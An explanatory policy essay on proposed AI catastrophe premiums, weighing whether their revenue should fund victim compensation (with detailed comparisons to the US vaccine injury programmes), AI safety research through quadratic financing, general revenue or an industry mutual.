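# What to do with the revenue from AI catastrophe premiums: compensation, safety research or general revenue

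## What an AI catastrophe premium is and where its revenue could go

An AI catastrophe premium is a charge that the developer of a highly capable AI system would pay to a government in return for indemnification, a promise to cover catastrophic losses for which the developer would otherwise be liable. The size of the charge depends on the estimated risk that the developer creates. As of December 2026, the premium is only a proposal. The independent researcher Cristian Trout worked out a detailed version in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024).

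A government that ran such a scheme would take in money every year and might go decades without a catastrophe to spend it on. People who favour the premium disagree about what to do with the money in the meantime. Others worry about the same risks but think the government should not charge the premium at all.

### Why developers can owe more than they can pay

The argument for a premium starts from ordinary accident law. A driver who has to pay for the injuries she causes has a reason to slow down. Tort law, under which injured people sue whoever harmed them, is supposed to give companies a similar reason to be careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that this fails when the harm is too large for any court to collect on. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a lesser disaster might still wreck the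 legal system. Even if the courts still worked, a million deaths would bankrupt the company long before it finished compensating the victims' families.

Insurance closes only a little of the gap. Weil believes policies cover at most around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh regulations, so $10 billion corresponds to about a thousand deaths. AI developers can get far less cover. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million, according to Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Specialist AI policies for ordinary businesses cover at most $50 million.

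Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion), but the developer's own expected bill is only $100 million (0.001 × $100 billion). Suppose also that a safety measure costing $300 million a year halves that chance. It would spare the public $500 million a year in expected damage, so it is worth its cost. But it would save the developer only $50 million a year, so a developer that considered only its own finances would turn it down. A high market value before a disaster overstates what the developer could pay afterwards, because its shares would presumably be worth far less.

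Lawyers and economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. It cannot pay the damages it could owe, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. Weil gives a starker example, a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. Eight billion lives valued at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm is a millionth of that, or $80 billion. Even on this crude accounting, which leaves out all future generations, the bet is bad for everybody else, though the company expects to profit from it.

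Victims bear some of the losses that the developer cannot pay. Trout argues that much of the loss falls on the government, whatever the law provides beforehand, because a government cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to refuse relief after a major disaster. The government is therefore already an insurer that charges no premium. This creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

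Governments have formally taken on this role before. According to CSIS, private insurers would cover nuclear accidents and terrorism only after a government had agreed to take the most extreme losses. Britain set up the terrorism reinsurer Pool Re in 1993, after an IRA bombing campaign had driven commercial reinsurers from the market, and the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. AI poses a similar problem because a single failure in a widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer normally covers claims with premiums from customers who don't claim, which it can't do if they all claim together.

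Trout concedes that this argument has a limit, because governments are also judgment-proof against extinction. A government could still charge a developer in advance for running that risk, but the indemnity it gave in return would be worth nothing.

Weil would deal with judgment-proof developers through the courts. When an AI system causes a harm that the developer can pay for but could have caused a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger harm that the developer risked. Trout doubts that this would work, because punitive damages have never served that purpose and might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Small accidents that resemble the large ones may also be hard to find, and juries' estimates would vary so much that a company might gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety. Trout would instead have the developer pay before any harm occurs.

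### How Trout's programme would work

Trout calls the scheme the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Joining would be mandatory for any developer that trains a model above a set threshold of "effective compute", which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training multiplied by a government agency's estimate of how efficient the algorithms are. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a threshold based on operations alone would miss some very capable models. Trout also wants developers to be strictly and exclusively liable for these disasters, so victims would not have to prove carelessness and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. That would put the whole risk on a few companies with money and expertise.

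A developer inside the scheme would pay a fee for each training run. To set the fee, the government needs to know how bad each kind of disaster would be and how likely it is. Trout would have an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security estimate the damage in various scenarios. There is some precedent for such estimates. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues for the same exercise on severe AI risks.

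The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of independent experts, insurers, government agencies and the developers themselves. The natural starting point for a fee is each scenario's probability multiplied by its damage, summed over all the scenarios. The scale would stay fixed until the next survey. A developer that skipped the last survey could not train a new frontier model until it took part in one.

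Nobody can check an expert's estimate of a catastrophe that has not occurred, so Trout encourages honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It scores respondents against one another. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer earns money if it is more common than the group predicted. In Prelec's formula, this part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share. For example, if 30% of respondents put the chance of some disaster at one in a thousand and the group had predicted that 20% would, that answer scores log(30/20), which is positive, so the people who gave it earn money.

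The trick works because someone who sincerely holds an opinion has a reason to think that others have seen the same evidence and reached the same view. She therefore expects her opinion to be more common than the rest of the group supposes, which makes it look to her like the best answer to give. This holds only if she expects most of the others to be honest too. The trick also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so experts who all share a mistaken belief will sincerely report it.

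Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since a low estimate means a low fee. Trout suggests either making the survey payments large enough to outweigh the saving, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee. The second remedy is meant to stop developers from lowballing together. They could all save money by agreeing to understate the risk, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. That may replace one bias with another, because a company whose answers affect only its rivals' fees has some reason to exaggerate. Trout relies mainly on having independent experts far outnumber developers, backed by heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers.

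The developer pays the fee in return for the indemnity, exchanging a large and uncertain liability for a known cost. The programme would have an expiry date or shift more of the risk back to the companies as they became able to manage it.

Trout recommends a fee that depends on effective compute, and the sample survey question is about the chance of disaster from "an AI trained on compute x", so a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same if they trained at the same scale. Yet Trout criticises the fees that US nuclear operators paid for their federal indemnity because regulators multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more carefully. Trout mentions individualised fees, so the survey could presumably cover each developer separately, but the paper doesn't explain how.

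Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, makes a related objection in the AXRP interview. Carbon dioxide is easy to tax because a ton does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the damage from a unit of compute varies. Weil would rather charge for misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, than for AI in general, but doubts that anyone can yet measure it before a system is released. Researchers at LawAI, a legal think tank, similarly think private insurers are unlikely to model the major AI risks accurately. Trout answers that a survey draws on what the developers privately know without making them reveal their secrets. That is plausible, but Trout admits that the survey method needs more testing. Any error in the estimates would also make the revenue too high or too low.

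### Budget terms and a running example

Trout says the scheme can be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity imposes on others, meant to make the actor take that harm into account. The tax is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, and a carbon tax is the usual example. The term covers only what the payer pays, and the government decides separately how to use the money.

General revenue goes into the common budget, where the legislature can spend it on anything it chooses. Earmarking a tax or charge means reserving its revenue by law for a stated purpose. For example, Congress could specify in the law creating the premium that its revenue may go only to victims of AI disasters.

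In the US federal budget, earmarked money often goes into a trust fund, an account that records those receipts and the spending they may support. The Treasury normally takes the cash and credits the fund with Treasury securities, so the balance is largely a claim by one part of the government on another. Spending it may also require an appropriation, a legislature's permission to spend. Even if a law reserved all the premium revenue for safety research, researchers could still have to wait for Congress to vote to release it.

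The competing proposals are easier to compare with some numbers. Imagine five frontier developers, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing $1 trillion of damage:

- each developer's premium is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year
- the five together pay $5 billion a year

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Nobody knows the true probability, and the premiums depend heavily on it. At 0.01% the five developers would pay a total of $500 million, and at 1% they would pay $50 billion. The example also simplifies Trout's scheme by charging per year instead of per training run, treating the five companies as identical, and adding nothing for running costs or uncertainty.

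The $5 billion equals the government's average annual loss. If the five risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is about 0.5%, or one in 200. The government would therefore receive $5 billion and pay no claims in nearly every year, but would owe $1 trillion in the rare year with a catastrophe.

### US policy in December 2026

The closest proposal to this scheme in current policy debate is the CSIS report's recommendation that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law of 1957. Private cover would pay first, then a pool to which the whole industry contributes after a loss, and then the federal government. The report takes its rough scale from an industry group's proposal for about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions. In the running example,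 that would leave well over $900 billion in losses for the federal government to cover or the victims to bear.

Allen wants Congress to stage the backstop, collecting data on AI incidents before it fixes the terms. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about the insurability of AI will prove exaggerated. Allen replies that in that case the backstop would never trigger and would cost nothing. That is true of cash. But a guarantee has a value to the companies that hold it even if it never pays out, and the recommendation names no charge for the federal layer. It is a backstop without a premium. (The report's funder, Fathom, developed the system of licensed private auditors that the report also recommends.)

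The Trump administration has preferred existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both took that position, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (October 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough, and few precedents settle whether the developer or the user must pay when an AI agent does damage. The administration softened its position in November, when officials from Trump's AI task force urged agencies at a White House meeting to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report serious incidents (Eastland, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, 2026). The advice concerned regulators' action over cyber incidents and does not stop victims from suing.

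The main proposals in Congress rely on testing, audits and lawsuits. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and undergo outside audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later introduced the audit provisions as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The draft includes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but unlike premiums, these fines would not buy insurance cover.

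A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. A separate bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

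Outside Congress, the strictest liability proposal is a model bill, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, even if no one could prove fault. This would increase developers' liabilities but not their ability to pay. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI has backed a bill that would instead shield frontier developers from civil liability for harm on a similar scale. Developers would get much of the benefit of an indemnity without paying for it, and victims would have no promise of payment from anyone.

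None of these bills and drafts contains a risk-priced premium, according to summaries by their sponsors or by outside lawyers and reporters. The new Congress may take up the subject afresh. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a former chair, published a plan that calls for federal safety standards and an independent audit before release (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). On the same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither plan's published outline includes a premium.

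### Four answers

If Congress did create a premium, it would have to decide where the $5 billion a year in the example should go. It could save the money in a compensation fund for the victims of a future catastrophe. It could also spend the money on AI safety research. Trout favours this use, with the government topping up projects that the developers choose to support. Or Congress could put the money into general revenue, as it does with most taxes.

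The fourth answer is that the government should not collect the money. The industry would keep it and carry more of the risk itself, either by promising to pay after a loss or by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier AI companies that would also enforce safety standards and pool their safety research.

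## The case for a compensation fund

Supporters of a compensation fund argue that the people at risk have the first claim on the premium revenue. The premium measures the average harm to which a developer exposes other people. Those people never agreed to the risk, and most of them own no shares in the company. If the government spends the money on something else, it has in effect billed the developer for their losses and kept the payment.

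The indemnity strengthens that claim because it leaves victims depending on a government promise instead of the company's assets. Regulators require private insurers to hold reserves against the policies they sell, and with a compensation fund, the government would meet a similar standard.

### Victims whom the courts would leave unpaid

A fund could also pay people who would lose in court. To win an ordinary negligence suit, an injured person has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the injury. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, points out that a patient has no claim unless she can show that somebody breached a duty, however serious her injury. Sie would instead pay patients harmed by medical AI through a no-fault programme. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers no-fault compensation for people harmed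 by AI agents. Such compensation pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame.

Trout's scheme would make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Victims would still have to prove causation, which could be harder after a catastrophe. Suppose that criminals use models from several companies to shut down hospitals' computers, and that patients die over the following week. Some of those patients would have died anyway, and nobody may ever work out which company's model was decisive. A fund that all the developers had paid into could compensate the families without settling that question. Its rules could also include a presumption that certain deaths in the affected hospitals resulted from the attack.

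Payment also would not depend on the developer's solvency or wait for its bankruptcy proceedings. The indemnity alone would ensure this, since the Treasury would owe the money even if it had saved none of it. The fund adds a reserve (whether it could ever be large enough is a separate question), a law that fixes in advance who can claim, and a staff to pay them.

### Designs for an AI fund

Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, but some machine-learning systems fail in ways nobody could foresee. To fill this gap, *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes guarantee schemes like those that repay depositors when a bank fails. Only AI companies would pay in, and riskier companies would pay more. Membership would preferably be compulsory, because a voluntary scheme tends to attract the least reliable companies.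 People could claim when the harm was unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. They would file with a government agency for the sector concerned and explain the grounds for an award. Anyone who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi want companies to contribute in advance. Money already in the fund makes the promise of compensation more credible, while a levy after a disaster hits companies when they can least afford it. In these respects the scheme closely resembles an AI catastrophe premium that the government saves for victims. But they did not have catastrophes in mind. They call a crisis large enough to drain the fund "a highly remote possibility" and conclude that it will probably never need a levy after the event. They allow that this could change, and a $1 trillion loss would change it.

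Another design, for the European Union, takes its definitions from the AI Act. Companies that put "high-risk" AI systems on the market would pay into the fund, and a distributor would pay in place of a provider based outside the EU. People with physical or psychological injuries and close relatives of the dead could claim. They would have to show that a high-risk system caused the harm, but not that it was defective, because arguments about defects would slow the payments. Claims for property damage would still go to court, and the fund might be able to recover its payments from whoever was responsible. This design, too, deals with accidents to individuals. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of its use, in hiring or medicine for example, so the classification is weak evidence of whether its developer could cause a catastrophe.

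In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Tran proposes a publicly financed fund to compensate people harmed by AI systems in regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a regulator relaxes some rules while companies test new products under supervision. Tran argues that a state that designs and supervises the experiment shares responsibility for the result. Victims would have to show harm and a causal link to the AI system, but not fault, negligence or a defect. The fund would run alongside strict liability. In a companion paper, *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025), Tran leaves open whether the fund should eventually replace lawsuits and how the state and the industry should split the cost. The harms Tran considers, such as discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, are widespread but not catastrophic.

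Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, does address catastrophes, including AI-enabled military systems that start or escalate a conflict, but is much warier of using public money for them. Vaccines protect everyone, whereas companies develop AI largely for profit, so a state-financed fund could leave them with the profits and the public with the losses. Financing the fund through premiums meets this objection until the fund runs out, at which point taxpayers would be paying for a private company's disaster. Tran discusses pooled funds as one possible element of an international system but does not propose a specific fund.

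Nobody has yet designed a compensation fund for the losses that AI catastrophe premiums are supposed to cover, so evidence on how one might work has to come from other hazards.

### How the US vaccine fund works

Tran's 2025 proposal and Sie's both use the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program as their model. Tran recounts that by 1984, lawsuits over a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus had left it with only one US manufacturer. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits and let injured people claim from a fund. An AI catastrophe premium offers a similar exchange, although AI developers face a small chance of one enormous claim rather than the steady run of claims that vaccine makers faced.

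The US vaccine injury compensation fund gets its money from an excise tax of 75 cents on each dose of a covered vaccine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). The tax does not vary with risk. Flu vaccines made up 48% of the doses distributed from 2006 to 2024 but 75% of the compensated petitions filed in those years, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that runs the programme. The fund is therefore a precedent for compensating victims, but not for setting charges according to risk.

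An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not against the manufacturer. The Vaccine Injury Table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon the symptoms must appear. If the petitioner's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government must prove another cause to avoid paying. For an unlisted injury, the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, using a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and the right timing. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) explains that even this is much easier than a civil suit, in which the petitioner would also have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

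Officials called special masters decide the petitions. The judges of the US Court of Federal Claims appoint them for four-year terms, and the law allows no more than eight. A petitioner who accepts an award gives up the right to sue over the same injury. Petitioners can sue if they reject the award or withdraw after 240 days without a decision, but the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects.

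When someone dies, the fund pays the estate $250,000, a fortieth of the value that US agencies put on a life. According to the website PolicyRisk, payments for pain and suffering are capped at the same amount. Survivors can also recover medical costs and lost earnings, but nobody can get punitive damages. The fund usually pays the petitioner's lawyer even if the claim fails, provided that it was filed in good faith and on a reasonable basis.

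A table of presumed injuries might help victims of AI more than any other part of the programme, but it may be hard to write in advance. Researchers can study what follows a vaccination because millions of people receive the same vaccine. No comparable data exist for AI catastrophes, so officials would probably have to write much of the table after a catastrophe, while claimants and companies lobbied them.

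The vaccine table is already open to political influence. The health secretary can change it by regulation. The department added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections in 2017, removed them in a January 2021 rule, and later rescinded that rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, news reports have speculated that the current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., may try to add autism, though opponents could challenge such a change in court. Aboulenein reports in *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries* that Kennedy, a longtime anti-vaccine activist, has since begun an initiative on vaccine injuries. Adding injuries to the table would increase payments from the fund without raising more tax.

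### What the vaccine fund has paid

Between the programme's start in 1988 and August 2026, the fund paid out nearly $5.7 billion. Petitioners received about $5.0 billion of it, and about $650 million went on legal fees and costs. The average award in the 2025 fiscal year was about $138,000. PolicyRisk puts the fund's balance at about $4.6 billion.

Half of all decided petitions, 13,310 out of 26,670, have won compensation. Between June 2024 and November 2025 the share was much higher, at about 85% (Pearlman 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). The lifetime figure is lower partly because the programme dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012, most of them probably from a wave of claims that blamed vaccines for autism.

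An award does not establish that a vaccine caused the injury. HRSA stresses that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that a vaccine was the cause. Supporters of a fund can count this as a success, because the fund pays people whose cases are too uncertain for a court. The drawback is that it probably also pays some people whom no vaccine hurt.

Some petitioners treat the programme as a step towards court. In 2022, hundreds of people sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against the human papillomavirus, and most had gone through the programme first. One lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions. In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that anyone who wants to sue must first file with the programme on time. The Congressional Research Service lists ways for Congress to discourage early exits, such as removing the 240-day limit or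 refusing to pay lawyers who use it. The designers of an AI fund would face the same choice. Letting victims leave and sue would still expose developers (or the government that indemnifies them) to the lawsuits the fund was supposed to replace, while preventing them from suing would make the fund's caps the most anyone could recover.

### A similar programme without its own tax

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a different scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers products that the government uses in health emergencies. HRSA also runs this scheme, but it has no dedicated tax and relies on money that Congress appropriates. The table compares the two programmes using HRSA's figures, including those in *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

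| | Vaccine programme (August 2026) | Countermeasures programme (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Money for awards | Tax on each dose | Appropriations |
| Time limit for filing over an injury | Three years | One year |
| Proof for an unlisted injury | More likely than not | "Compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence |
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
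| Claims found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (1.9%) |
| Claims undecided | About 3,400 | 6,756 |

Only 90 people have received money from the countermeasures programme. Another 45 eligible claimants are waiting to learn how much they will get, and 14 others had no losses that the programme covers.

The programme's rules, rather than the missing tax, appear to explain the denials. Of the 7,855 claims that the programme has denied, 3,081 lacked medical records and 2,673 arrived too late. Another 1,682 did not meet the standard of proof or did not involve a covered injury, and 419 concerned products outside the programme or did not name one. Lack of money is not among the reasons, so people with the same claims would still lose if Congress introduced a tax but kept the rules.

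The one-year limit would be especially harmful after a disaster whose effects take time to appear. Tran notes that the main European treaty on nuclear liability, as amended, allows thirty years for personal injury claims because radiation can cause illness long after exposure.

A lack of funding for lawyers probably explains some of the missing records. The vaccine fund has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on lawyers, who help petitioners gather their documents. The countermeasures programme doesn't pay for lawyers, and missing records are its most common reason for denying claims. Congress could appropriate money for legal help without a dedicated tax, but the decision to pay for it is easier when a fund already holds billions of dollars.

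Funding also determines which programme a person can use. The vaccine fund can pay only for injuries from vaccines that Congress has taxed, which has kept out people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. Covering them would take an act of Congress and new regulations. By March 2026, people had filed almost 11,000 COVID-19 vaccine claims with the stricter programme instead.

An AI fund could repeat this mistake. If it covered only harm from developers that pay the premium, it would exclude people hurt by a foreign model or by one just below Trout's compute threshold, even though victims have no say in whose model harms them. The EU addresses a similar problem with road accidents by requiring each member state to have a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. In Germany, motor insurers contribute to that body, so careful drivers presumably pay for it indirectly. An AI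 fund could cover all victims in the same way, but developers would then pay for risks they did not create, and the premium would no longer match each company's own risk.

### Slow payments and a growing balance

One objection to a fund is that its balance can grow while victims wait for compensation. The vaccine fund paid out about $207 million in the 2025 fiscal year, so a balance of $4.6 billion would last about 22 years at that rate. Yet a decision takes two to three years on average, although Congress meant the process to take no more than 240 days. About 3,400 petitioners are waiting.

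Too few people are available to decide the cases, so more money in the fund would not shorten the queue. The limit of eight special masters has stayed in place while new petitions have risen by 62% in ten years. The tax guarantees money for awards, but the special masters' staff and the government's lawyers and medical reviewers depend on what Congress appropriates for them. Congress could fix this by lifting the limit and letting the number of staff rise automatically with the number of claims. It could write the same rule into an AI fund from the start.

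A large balance also means something different in an AI fund. Vaccine claims arrive every year, so 22 years of reserves looks excessive. In the running example, the chance of a catastrophe is about one in 200 each year, and a fund that was not growing in the quiet years would be failing at its purpose. (Whether a legislature would leave the money alone for that long is another question.)

The delay is the more serious part of the objection, because the claims from a catastrophe would arrive all at once. The vaccine programme decides about 1,300 petitions a year, so it would need more than 75 years to decide claims from 100,000 injured people. The countermeasures programme may be a better guide, because most of its claims came from a single event. It was a small office with little to do until COVID-19, which accounts for all but 608 of its 14,760 claims. Nearly half of the COVID-19 claims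 are still undecided, and since claimants had only a year to file, many of them have probably been waiting since 2021 or 2022.

An AI fund would also go decades with few claims and then receive a great many at once. Supporters could reasonably answer that this is a reason to prepare for the surge, since courts would handle it even more slowly. The fund could pay a fixed sum for every death within days and settle disputed injuries later. It could also keep a list of judges and doctors to call up in an emergency.

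A legal deadline would not be enough to ensure quick decisions. In 1989, Congress cut the time limit for deciding vaccine-injury claims from 365 days to 240 and let petitioners withdraw if the programme missed it. A government audit cited by the Congressional Research Service found that petitions filed in the 15 years from 1999 took an average of five and a half years, or about three and a half excluding the autism cases.

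## The case for paying for safety research

Supporters of safety research would rather spend the premium revenue on making a catastrophe less likely, because a compensation fund helps people only after an AI system has hurt them. Compensation moves a loss from the victims to whoever pays them, and it cannot bring back the dead. Prevention avoids the loss altogether and is the only one of the two that helps against extinction.

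If the government spent the premium revenue on research, victims would still have a legal claim to the compensation it promised, but they would lose the reassurance of a reserve.

Suppose that a $300 million research project would cut each of the five developers' annual chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.09%. Suppose also that the improvement lasts only a year, because new kinds of model then make it obsolete. Expected damage would fall from $5 billion to $4.5 billion, so the project would save $500 million and be well worth its cost. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows how much safety a dollar of research buys.)

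### Why developers would spend too little

No developer would pay for that $300 million project alone. If premiums rose and fell with risk, the project would save each company only $100 million in premiums, so each would do best to let the others pay for it and then read the results.

Published safety research is what economists call a public good, because one developer's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. A developer could keep its findings secret, but then its rivals' models would be no safer, and the public is exposed to the models of all five companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), whose author now works for an AI insurance company, adds that safety research has large upfront costs and that the race for market share distorts what companies choose to study. Insurers sometimes pay for safety research, and a mutual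 insurer owned by the developers might pool it.

Trout argues that the premium already makes safety research easier to fund. Without the premium, potential victims gain most from the research, but they are millions of strangers who cannot organise to pay for it. The premium transfers their interest in safety to a few companies, so only those companies need to cooperate.

Safety research also gives developers another way to respond to the premium. A developer that doesn't know how to make its models safer can only pay or train less. However, funding the research from premiums amounts to a partial refund. In a hackathon proposal for a tax on training large models, Sammet and Wale suggest that research into how AI systems work could also help officials identify dangerous models, and so charge for the right ones.

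### How Quadratic Financing works

Trout would have developers, rather than officials, pick the projects. Developers and the research institutions they work with would propose them, and each developer would give money to the ones it liked. The government would then top up each project under a rule called Quadratic Financing. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) devised the rule in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* for sponsors who want to support public goods but don't know which ones people value.

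To find a project's total funding, take the square root of each contribution, add the roots together and square the result:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Here F is the total and c₁, c₂ and so on are the contributions. The government pays the difference between F and what the contributors gave.

- Four developers give $1 million each. The square root of a million is 1,000, so the roots add up to 4,000 and the project gets $16 million. The government pays $12 million of it.
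- One developer gives $4 million. The root is 2,000, its square is $4 million, and the government adds nothing.
- The same developer gives $2 million under its own name and $2 million through a company it secretly controls. The project gets $8 million, so the disguise has drawn $4 million from the government.

The top-up is meant to remove each contributor's incentive to let others pay. When one developer adds a dollar, the project's funding rises by the sum of the square roots of all contributions divided by the square root of that developer's own contribution. With four equal contributors, the increase is $4. A developer that gets a quarter of the benefit from each dollar of research therefore gets the full benefit of one dollar of research for each dollar it gives.

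Buterin and colleagues prove the general result by finding when each self-interested contributor stops giving. It stops when its benefit from one more dollar of research has fallen to the square root of its own contribution divided by the sum of all the contributors' square roots. These fractions add up to 1, so giving stops when another dollar of research is worth $1 to the whole group, which is the efficient level. With ordinary donations, four equal developers would stop much sooner, when another dollar was still worth $4 to the group.

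For the $300 million project, five developers could give $12 million each and the government would add $240 million. Each developer would pay $12 million to save $100 million. If one dropped out, however, the total would fall to $192 million, and the project might not go ahead. If the five gave $250 million each, the government's top-up would take the whole $5 billion of annual premiums.

### Whether the rule suits five rivals

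"Efficient" here means efficient for the contributors, who do not include the people a catastrophe would kill. Trout's premium is meant to correct this. If it equals the expected harm to the public, a developer that wants a lower premium values research as much as the public does. But this requires accurate premiums, and Trout's depend on a survey of experts. A developer would therefore gain as much from research that merely reassured the experts as from research that reduced the danger.

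The proof also assumes that contributors care only about their own benefit. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) shows that the rule leads to too much spending when contributors care about one another, because each then gives partly on the others' behalf. AI developers are competitors, so the rule would probably lead to too little. Suppose each of the five developers counts a dollar saved by any rival as a loss of 10 cents to itself. The four rivals' savings would then cancel 40% of its own benefit, and the five would stop giving while another dollar of research was still worth $1.67 to them in total. If each counted the loss as 25 cents, they would give nothing.

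Another assumption is that contributors know how much the others value each project. Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, drop this assumption and find that quadratic funding is efficient only in special cases, such as when nobody's best contribution depends on what others give. It is never fully efficient when contributors are unsure whether a project deserves any money. Developers keep private the information that would settle such questions. But having only five developers may reduce the problem, because the estimated losses grew with the number of contributors.

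Finally, contributors are assumed to ignore how their gifts affect the government's budget. That is reasonable for one donor among thousands, but if there were only five developers, each would notice that a large top-up for a rival's favourite project left less for its own.

### Evidence from Gitcoin

Most of the field evidence comes from Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that has used the rule to fund open-source software and similar projects. Companies and foundations supply a fixed pool for each round, usually $50,000 to $200,000, and the platform scales down the top-ups to fit the pool.

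Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two quadratic funding rounds held that year. In the main categories, the top-ups due under the full rule exceeded the pool in less than four days. They were about 12 to 20 times the pool by the end of the first round. In the second round, they reached 50 times the pool in two categories and 120 times in another. Donors enlarged the pools by 25% halfway through the first round, but this made almost no difference.

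The shortage arose because the top-up grows with the square of the number of contributors, and the two rounds had 1,234 and 4,953 of them. The top-up for five developers could never exceed four times what they gave, so a government might be able to pay it in full. If it paid only 10% of each top-up, the rule would lose most of its effect, because an extra dollar from one of five equal contributors would bring $1.40 of research instead of $5. Buterin and colleagues show that a scaled-down pool is still divided among projects roughly as it should be, but their result requires many contributors. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* makes this point. The post, by someone who co-wrote the incomplete-information paper, is generally sceptical about using the rule in philanthropy.

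Collusion is a greater danger with five contributors. Suppose two developers each have $4 million and a project. If each backs only its own project, neither gets a top-up. If each splits its money evenly between the two projects, each project gets $8 million. In a single round, either company would do better to take the other's $2 million and give nothing back. But Pasquini shows that the arrangement can last when rounds repeat, since a company that cheats can expect no help next time. At least 20% of the contributions that Gitcoin project teams made to other projects were reciprocated. Some of that may have been innocent, because people in the same field often admire one another's work.

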